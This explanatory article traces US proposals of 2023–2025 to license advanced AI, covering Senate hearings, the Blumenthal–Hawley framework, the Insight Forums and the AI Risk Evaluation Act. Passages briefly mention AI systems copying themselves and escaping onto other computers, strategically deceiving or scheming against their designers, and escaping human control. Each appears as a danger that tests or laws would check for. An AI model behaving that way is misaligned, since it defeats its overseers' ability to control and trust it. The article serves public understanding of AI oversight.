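# US proposals of 2023 to license advanced AI: the Senate framework, the forums and the draft bills

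## What it means to license AI, and who proposed it in 2023

A license is a government permission that a person or company must hold before starting an activity. In the United States, operators of nuclear power plants, doctors and vaccine makers all need one. In 2023, several senators, some AI companies and a new advocacy group in Washington proposed requiring licenses for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A company would have needed federal permission before building such a system or before releasing one to the public.

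The proposals followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and can therefore answer questions and write. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a page of principles for a licensing law. Senate leaders held the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with executives, researchers and critics. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, drafted its own bill and offered it to Congress. No licensing proposal became law, and there is still no general federal license for AI models. Koonin, writing on federal AI policy, notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

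### Licenses and the alternatives to them

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article from Stanford, describes a license as authority to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. The agency does most of its work before granting the license. Nuclear power is a clear American example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes two procedures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Under the older one, a company first applies for a construction permit, with a safety analysis that covers the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. The NRC's staff compare the design with the regulations, an independent committee of reactor experts reviews the application, and a three-member board holds a public hearing. The company then needs an operating license to run the plant. The newer procedure combines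 the two permissions in one license, but the company still may not start the reactor until the commission has verified that it completed the required inspections and tests.

Registration is a much lighter duty. The company tells the government that it exists and what it does. Businesses that make, pack or store food must register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless an exemption applies. The FDA assigns a registration number, but the federal rule *What does assignment of a registration number mean?*, reproduced by FindLaw, states that the number does not imply approval of the facility or its products. People still confuse registration with approval. The FDA (2026) has warned that online marketplaces, including TikTok Shop, ask food sellers for a copy of their registration before listing a product, and that some businesses register when they do not need to.

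Reporting is a duty to inform the government of particular events or facts. Makers of medical devices, for instance, must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their products. A report can lead the agency to act, but the company does not have to wait for an answer before continuing.

Under certification, someone, often the manufacturer, vouches that a product meets a standard. The United States regulates cars this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, and the carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets them. NHTSA issues no approvals or approval stickers, but it has run a program of compliance tests since 1968. Carmakers must also notify owners of safety defects and provide a remedy. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) covers these duties in separate chapters.

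Liability comes last, because it applies only after harm has happened. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California jury in 1978 ordered Ford to pay a passenger who was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. The prospect of such verdicts gives companies a reason to be careful, but they do not need an official's approval in advance. Under strict liability, which CAIP wanted for extreme harms from AI models, a company pays even if it took reasonable care.

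A law that requires "registration" can in effect require a license. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing the costs and benefits of its use, so Guha and colleagues count this as a registration that works like a license. A better test than the name is whether an official can refuse approval and whether the company must stop if the official does. Blumenthal and Hawley used both words in the same paragraph. Companies would "register" with an oversight body, but theirs is a licensing proposal because companies would also need licenses that depended on testing and risk management.

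In July 2023, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks discussed all of these tools for AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues). They wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To make developers follow safety standards, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to punish, and licenses to release a model or perhaps even to develop one. They doubted that certification alone would be enough. They argued for acting early because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly. If those three points are right, liability would come too late for the worst cases, but anyone who doubts them has a fair argument for starting with registration and reporting, which cost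 less and would show whether the danger is real.

### From a page of principles to a law

A bill, a framework and a proposal differ in how much work remains before Congress can vote, though newspapers in 2023 often used the three words interchangeably.

A framework describes what a law should achieve, but it has no legal text and no force. Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is five paragraphs long in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals. These still had to be turned into statutory language, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

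Model legislation is written as a statute, with definitions, powers and penalties, but by people outside Congress, who cannot introduce it themselves. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) drafted legislation this way. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced in August 2023 that the group had already proposed legislation for a federal authority to license advanced AI systems. CAIP did not publish the fuller text, which sorts AI systems into tiers of concern, until April 2024. On its *Model Legislation* page (2024), CAIP said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the text.

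A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress publishes for comment before filing a bill. A recent example is the draft Great American AI Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from June 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

An introduced bill is text that a member has formally filed. It receives a number, prefixed S. in the Senate or H.R. in the House, and goes to a committee responsible for its subject. The formal legislative process begins only at this point, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chamber's leaders then decide whether to give the bill floor time. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill without support from both parties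 rarely passes.

The other chamber must then pass identical text. If it passes a different version, the two chambers have to settle the differences and vote again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

All this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. Bills that have not passed by the end lapse, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the bill, which gets a new number and starts again in committee. Sponsors often do this. Lenhart (2023), *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*, a George Washington University inventory of bills, lists the Online Privacy Act and the Digital Platform Commission Act under "Reintroductions." The 2023 licensing proposals fell within the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025.

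### Compute, benchmarks and open weights

Whoever writes a licensing law has to state which AI systems need the license. Three technical ideas come up in nearly every attempt.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

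training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about twice as much work, another four.

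For example, the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times as much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls that order the first working example of a compute threshold.

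The rule covers the main training run but not later training on top of it. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the active ones. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas a training threshold needs the total number of operations. Even some careful writers on AI law confuse the two.

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare models by score. The main one for the 2023 proposals is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Larsen explained that CAIP set its proposed threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%, because anybody who wanted a weaker model could simply use Llama 2. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so an agency could require a license for the training itself, but a benchmark score can't be measured until there is a model to test.

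Llama 2 was the obvious point of comparison because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it on their own machines and modify it. No agency can recall copies once they are in circulation, so any refusal of permission has to come before release. Developers often attach a "license" to such models, but this is a copyright license, which sets terms for users and is unrelated to government permission. Anderljung and colleagues call such models "open-source" even when those terms restrict what users may do.

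### Who proposed what, and when

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license the development of advanced AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, report that Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, backed "an agency that issues a license and can take it away" at the same hearing. Microsoft soon called for licensing as well, for both large models and the data centers that host them. The same Stanford group cautions that companies asking for licensing may also profit from it, since a license can keep out smaller competitors.

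Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, instead presented a set of goals in a June speech, which he called the SAFE Innovation framework. He argued that Congress should hold forums with industry, labor and critics rather than rely on the usual hearings, as Semafor reported in *Schumer push marks the summer of AI regulation* (2023). The forums produced no bill text of their own.

In July 2023, Senators Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required the largest digital platforms, including some AI companies, to obtain a federal license. The Democrats Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had already filed the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have created a new agency for digital platforms. *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, published in mid-September by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit separate from CAIP, noted that none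 of the AI bills it discussed had come to a vote. Late in that Congress, senators filed another bill on advanced AI, S. 5616, whose findings emphasize the danger that AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons.

| Date | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Product release |
| May 16, 2023 | Altman asks senators for a licensing agency | Testimony at a hearing |
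| June 21, 2023 | Schumer presents SAFE Innovation | Principles, in a speech |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation* | Outside white paper, no bill text |
| July 27, 2023 | Warren and Graham announce the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, S. 2597 | Filed bill |
| August 28, 2023 | CAIP introduces itself, with a first draft of its legislation | Text by an outside group |
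| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework | One page of principles |
| September 13 to December 6, 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums | Closed meetings |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive order, with reporting duties and no license |
| April 9, 2024 | CAIP publishes the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Model legislation by an outside group |
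| December 2024 | Senators introduce S. 5616 | Filed bill |
| January 3, 2025 | The 118th Congress ends | Pending bills lapse |

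## Starting from principles: the Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley were well placed to start work on a licensing law because they led the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The subcommittee held a series of hearings on AI in 2023, and licensing came up most in those of May 16, July 25 and September 12. The senators announced their framework on September 8, so of these three hearings, only the last gave witnesses a chance to comment on it.

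| Hearing | Witness | Position on licensing |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | For a new agency that licenses models above a threshold |
| May 16 | Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM | Doubted the need for a new agency; open to licenses for some tools |
| May 16 | Gary Marcus, emeritus professor at New York University | For an agency and a safety review before wide release |
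| July 25 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI | For compulsory tests before release, under any suitable agency |
| July 25 | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the University of Montreal | For licenses for people and organizations |
| July 25 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley | For licensing, a national agency and forced recalls |
| September 12 | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | For licenses for the most powerful models and high-risk uses |
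| September 12 | William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia | Wanted the threshold for a license to depend on the use |
| September 12 | Woodrow Hartzog, law professor at Boston University | For rules on design as well as outputs, and bans on some facial recognition |

### Altman's license and the objections to it

In his opening statement, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities," according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as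 whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check the results, in addition to the company or the agency.

Senator Graham compared AI with nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can simply decide to build a reactor because a commission governs the work and issues licenses. He asked all three witnesses whether AI needed an agency too. Marcus agreed at once. He had in mind a process like the FDA's review of drugs, in which a company would have to show that its system's benefits outweigh the harms before offering it to, say, 100 million people. The agency could also recall the product afterwards.

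Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, rather than for the technology itself. She argued that existing regulators already covered many of those uses and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present harms. IBM's opposition was softer than Graham's questioning made it seem. When he asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes." When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely."

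Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, saw problems with both positions. She told Altman that she could not picture a licensing scheme big enough for such a vast technology. She told Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so it would be hard to separate the two under a law based only on uses.

Altman replied that he wanted licenses not for current models but for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Four months later, however, the framework gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as its example of a system to cover.

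Altman was less clear about where his threshold lay. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told him that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked him to attempt a definition. Altman said the easiest method would be a threshold based on the computing power that goes into a model. It would have to change over time, and might come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a test of capability, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman, answering off the cuff, named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and to help create new biological agents.

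Altman's persuasion test is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Marcus had already told the senators about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which language models with built-in opinions changed their users' views. If that counts as persuasion, the models of May 2023 would have needed licenses. The biological test applies to a more dangerous kind of system that was further off, so Altman's two examples would have produced very different laws.

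Hawley was skeptical of creating an agency. He said companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman, and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since a case can take a decade, and saw gaps in the law on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. Blumenthal wanted an agency but warned that without money and scientific expertise, ten new agencies would achieve little, because the companies' scientists would "run circles around them."

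### July: tests before release

By the July hearing, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory body. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he listed the rules on which he saw agreement forming between the parties, beginning with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. He wanted the hearing to move from general principles to specific recommendations for "real laws, enforceable laws."

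Amodei proposed that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before their developers could release them, with third parties and government security experts running some of the tests. He did not ask for a license by name, but his proposal is close to a license to release a model, because someone could refuse and the company would then have to stop. He called it "basically prior restraint." He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

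Amodei's urgency came from work on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help someone make one. Some steps require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei expected that systems two or three years later might supply all of it. He asked Congress to aim for restraints by 2025 or 2026, but it has passed none. He had extrapolated his forecast from one company's study, and the details stayed largely private, so senators had to take much of it on trust.

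Amodei also identified the main weakness in his own proposal, which was that the science of testing was in its infancy. If nobody can measure the danger, he said, official approval becomes "a rubber stamp." Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for its tests, while another company, as he recalled, had used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei was sympathetic but thought it more important that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

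Bengio asked directly for licenses. People and organizations with access to powerful systems would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm, and would have to allow independent audits. He roughly estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts against human interests and escapes control, by perhaps a hundredfold. He said some risk would remain because some people will ignore the rules, and he also wanted public research on defenses.

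Russell supported licensing and a national agency, but he put most weight on recalls. If a system broke a rule, for example by copying itself or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the developer would have to take it off the market until the company could show it would not happen again. He had seen estimates of roughly $10 billion a month going into companies pursuing general AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He argued that no agency could match that, but a company that faced losing its product would spend its own money on understanding how its systems work.

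Blumenthal then pointed out a gap in existing law. Aviation authorities collect reports of accidents and incidents, but an AI company that discovered a serious failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses favored such a duty, and the framework included it.

### Five parts on one page

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework as a single page with five headings. The part on licensing comes first.

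The framework applies to companies that build "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and to companies whose models are used in "high-risk situations," for which the senators' example was facial recognition. Both groups would have to register with an independent oversight body. To obtain a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Data governance usually means control over where training data comes from and how a company handles it. The senators defined none of the four in the framework, and they did not specify who is qualified to run the tests, a question Blumenthal had raised in July.

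The oversight body could audit companies that seek licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general, an office both Blumenthal and Hawley had held, enforce the law alongside it. The body would also monitor technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, a response to the concern about regulatory capture that Hawley had raised in May.

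The framework does not mention refusing or revoking a license, although Altman and Graham had agreed in May that the agency should be able to revoke one. It also sets no penalty for working without a license and does not specify when a company needs one. "Companies developing" suggests that the duty starts during development, while "pre-deployment testing" suggests a check before release, after the developer has trained the model.

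The second part concerns legal responsibility. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company, and the oversight body could also act against it. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. The framework thus combines Hawley's proposal from May with the agency he had doubted. The senators also wanted direct bans on some harms already occurring, such as sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

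To protect national security, Congress would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency provisions would require developers to disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy, safety and limitations. Researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to mark AI-generated deepfakes. The oversight body would run a public database of models and of serious incidents.

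The last part protects consumers and children. Companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations would need "safety brakes." Blumenthal had used that term in July, crediting Microsoft, for a way to shut down a system that got out of control. The framework's examples are milder: notice that AI is making a decision about someone, and a right to have a human review it. Consumers would have control over how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

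Only the licensing part of the framework depends on a new system of permission. Congress could have passed most of the rest separately, and before the July hearing the two senators had already filed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which covered one part of it.

### "Register" and "license"

The list of covered models appears in the registration requirement. Companies developing those models "should be required to register with an independent oversight body." The next sentence begins "Licensing requirements should include the registration of information about AI models." The first sentence requires companies to register, and the second makes registering information about each model part of getting a license. The senators never wrote that every company that must register must also hold a license, though the heading, "Establish a Licensing Regime," makes that the natural reading.

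It is also unclear whether the license would cover a company or a model. Bengio had spoken of licensing people and organizations, as states license doctors. Audits of "companies seeking licenses" fit that idea, but information about individual models better fits a product license, like the approval of a drug. A licensed company could release new models without asking again, whereas under a product license it would need approval for each one.

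Summaries written at the time described the framework's registration rule differently. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, mentioned only general-purpose models and left out facial recognition. The law firm Kramer Levin gave ChatGPT as the example, but that is a product, and the senators had named GPT-4, one of the models behind it. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) says companies would "apply for and receive a license" for models like GPT-4 and does not mention uses such as facial recognition. These are small slips or simplifications in short summaries, but if careful readers described the definition in three different ways, it was not ready for a statute.

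### Defining a system by example

Naming GPT-4 suited a page of principles. Everyone at the hearings knew the model, and many senators or their staff had tried OpenAI's products. Companies could tell roughly what Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind from the example, without an argument about numbers that few members of Congress could have followed. It also let the two senators agree on a direction and leave the technical work for later. And it gave companies no exact limit to stay just below, as a numerical threshold would have.

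The framework introduces GPT-4 with "e.g.", as an example of a sophisticated model, so GPT-4 is certainly covered, but the framework does not specify how much weaker a model can be and still count as sophisticated. Comparing other models with GPT-4 would have been hard anyway, because OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Marcus had complained in May that outsiders also did not know what data OpenAI trained it on.

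Later versions raise a more basic problem. If "sophisticated" means "about as capable as GPT-4," the law covers more developers every year as that level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. If it means "among the most advanced of its day," the threshold rises as the industry advances, and eventually a model as capable as GPT-4 needs no license. The wording allows both readings, but they rest on different views of the danger. Someone who fears misuse of a GPT-4-level model needs the fixed standard, since that danger does not shrink when better models come out. The moving standard suits Altman's concern with future systems.

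Fine-tuned copies are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Bengio explained in July that a person can adapt a released model very cheaply, for example to act as an internet troll, whereas the original training costs something like $100 million. If fine-tuning counts as "developing" a general-purpose model, a great many students and small firms would have to register. If it doesn't, someone with no duties could undo a developer's safety work with a cheap second round of training.

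The word "sophisticated" is ambiguous for small models that match the ability of larger ones, as it is for large but mediocre models. Altman had told Ossoff that better algorithms would let developers achieve the same ability with less computing power. If "sophisticated" refers to what a model can do, an efficient small model counts. If it refers to the scale and cost of building the model, it may not. The senators' example, GPT-4, doesn't resolve this because it was both very able and very expensive.

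These are not serious faults in a page meant to start a discussion, but they would be in a licensing law, because a company has to know before it begins work whether it needs a license. Congress could keep the example in the statute and let an agency write the precise rule, but it would then have to tell the agency what to aim at, and so would face the same choices.

### Why there are two triggers

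The framework covers some models because of what they can do and others because of how people use them. Altman had argued for the first approach in May and Montgomery for the second, and each covers cases the other misses. A facial recognition system may be small and able to do only one thing, so a test of general ability would not cover it, yet it can lead the police to the wrong person. GPT-4 has no single use, and Hirono's example of the joke and the election fraud shows why a law on uses alone is awkward for such a model.

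The combination also suited the two senators, because neither trigger alone would have covered all their concerns. Blumenthal worried about pandemics and loss of control as well as deepfakes and jobs, while Hawley spoke mostly about workers, children, consumers and the power of large technology companies.

But the wording of the use trigger is flawed, because it requires the company developing a model used in a high-risk situation to register, even if someone else uses it there. Suppose a company publishes a modest open-weight model and a police department, without telling anyone, builds it into a system for identifying suspects. Read literally, the framework would then require the company to register. The section on consumers is better worded, since it places duties on companies "deploying" AI in high-risk situations. The senators also gave facial recognition as the only example of a high-risk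 situation for licensing, so the other uses still had to be specified.

### Ossoff asks Microsoft for a threshold

On September 12, four days after the announcement, Ossoff returned to the subject he had raised with Altman and asked Brad Smith which technologies, services and products a law should cover. The Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing by a Washington government-relations firm, records that Smith described three layers: the most powerful models, the high-risk applications, and the data centers that run AI. The framework has equivalents of the first two layers but no license for data centers.

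Ossoff then suggested that as more companies trained AI systems, less sophisticated models could spread and still cause serious harm, and he asked how powerful a model should be before the law covered it. Smith gave no figure. He called this a critical question that many people in the industry were trying to answer, especially for open-source models, and said the difficulty of setting the threshold was part of the reason a licensing regime would be hard to establish. He added that licenses should not be so hard to get that only a few major companies could have them.

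Choosing a better threshold would not resolve Ossoff's worry. Altman and Smith both wanted to spare small developers, but any threshold that does so also spares weaker models that may do harm in large numbers. Raising the threshold would exempt more of these models, while lowering it would burden more small developers. The use trigger could cover some of the weaker models, but only when someone uses them in a recognized high-risk setting, and criminals are unlikely to register.

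Smith was more specific than the framework about who should hold the license. He said the developer of certain models should need a license to sell a model, and should get it only after someone had certified the model as safe. Dally, whose company supplied most of the chips for advanced AI, preferred to look at applications. He said a model for medical diagnosis carries more risk than one that controls a building's temperature, and the threshold should reflect that. He also thought governments would find it easier to regulate a model's use than its creation, particularly across borders.

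Smith and Blumenthal differed over the role of a single agency. Smith thought licensing was a strong start for the most powerful models and riskiest uses, but warned that it would not be enough and that no single agency could handle every application. He wanted every federal agency to learn how to assess AI. Blumenthal agreed that wide expertise was needed but thought a single oversight body was crucial. The two ideas can coexist if that body licenses general-purpose models while, for example, the FDA continues to regulate medical devices, but the framework does not divide the work this way.

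### Praise and requests for detail

Microsoft publicly supported the framework. Smith called it "a strong and positive step" toward regulating AI, a remark that the Center for AI Policy quoted in its own response. At the hearing he also pointed to the framework's licensing obligation when Hawley objected to trusting companies with children's safety. In July Hawley had cited press reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent, so the company had a financial interest in the model that the senators had chosen as their example. Its endorsement shows that one large firm could accept a license, but it is little evidence of how smaller firms would fare.

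The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, responded favorably. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But CSET argued that to license companies properly, lawmakers first had to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm that the companies would have to address. It offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, as a starting point. Defining the license's purpose before its scope would also help drafters set the threshold, because they could ask which models are able to cause the harms it should prevent.

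In its October 24 response, CAIP endorsed the licensing part and asked for specific criteria in the legal text. It wanted the oversight body to be able to adjust the thresholds, because developers can get different levels of ability from the same amount of computation. CAIP pointed to Anthropic's use of "effective compute," a measure that accounts for more efficient methods as well as the number of operations. A fast-track exemption would let the body approve models with no catastrophic potential, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting.

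CAIP also suggested that the licensing body examine how developers make their models safe, how they protect them from theft, and what dangerous things the models can do, such as writing malicious software or deceiving people strategically. These criteria were much more concrete than the framework's four undefined programs. CAIP ended by urging Congress to pass the framework into law, though there was still no bill to vote on.

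### The promised text and the 2025 bill

CSET had noted news reports that a bill would follow. Blumenthal had spoken of a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but it never appeared. The copy that AGORA collected in September 2024, a year after the announcement, still had only the original five paragraphs. The two senators had not introduced a licensing bill based on them when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

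In the next Congress, on September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that they were pitching the plan as President Trump moved away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy in place of the framework's independent oversight body and license.

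The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order of 2023. The definition no longer covers systems because of their use, such as facial recognition. A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for commerce, including by taking steps to begin a training run.

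The bill settles some questions that the 2023 example left open. It covers later versions of a model if they pass the threshold, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a covered model as a developer, though it does not define "substantially." A model below the threshold is not covered, even if it is equally capable. Altman had told the senators that a compute limit would have to change with the technology. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires both chambers and, ordinarily, the president's signature.

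The Secretary would set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Its staff would test systems for signs of several dangers, including loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deception of the system's designers or operators. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include the system's code, training data and trained parameters. No one could deploy an advanced system, including by releasing it as open source, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

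The bill resembles a licensing law because a developer must deal with the government before releasing its model, but it sets no standard that the model must pass. The program gives the developer a report on the risks it found, and a company that has cooperated may release the model even if the report is alarming. An official can therefore stop a company that refuses to take part, but has no stated power to stop one because its model is dangerous. In 2023 Amodei had wanted models to pass tests before release, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testing but not a passing result.

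In practice, the bill would still put some pressure on companies. The Secretary decides what material to request, and a slow program could delay a release because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, concluded that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight of developers but is still a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would turn into active regulation.

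The bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements," based on the test results. The program would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization," if AI seemed likely to become superintelligent, meaning that it would match or exceed people in most areas and might escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

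In 2023 the senators wanted to create a license first and settle its content later, but in 2025 they wanted evidence before deciding on licensing. The later approach addresses CSET's request for clearer definitions and Amodei's warning about rubber stamps, though it leaves dangerous models on the market while the department gathers that evidence.

Congress has not acted on this plan either. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, not to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal had held their hearings. In June 2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that referral, made the day the bill was introduced, as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

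## Consulting before drafting: the Senate AI Insight Forums

Blumenthal and Hawley questioned witnesses in public and then published principles for a law. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, chose to consult in private before anyone drafted a bill. Between September 13 and December 6, 2023, he held nine meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates discussed AI in front of senators and their staff. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

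The four senators formed the Senate AI Working Group. Their report the following May explained that they chose to hold forums because AI does not fit the jurisdiction of any single committee and because people from different parts of the field rarely met to argue with each other. They wanted the forums to complement committee hearings, and they expected the committees to write the bills.

| Date (2023) | Theme | Participants listed |
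|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 31 |
| October 24 | Supporting innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
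| December 6 | National security | 21 |

No forum was devoted to licensing, so it came up piecemeal, mostly at the opening forum and the one on doomsday scenarios.

### The guest list and the closed doors

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) covers the forums for Tech Policy Press, a news site, using official statements and interviews with participants. More than 65 senators came to the opening forum, but they could not ask questions, and the hosts kept reporters out. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had introduced a licensing bill with Lindsey Graham that summer, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent."

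Other critics objected to the choice of guests. About 60 percent of those at the opening forum were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Justine Bateman, a writer and director, pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests was an artist. The forum on high-impact uses included the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and several people in the room told Miller that the chief executive got a notable amount of the speaking time. The 21 participants at the national security forum included two civil liberties groups and one union, but most came from the technology and defense industries.

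The guest list became more balanced after September. Of the 108 people who took part in the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. This partly addresses the complaint about who was invited, but not the one about secrecy.

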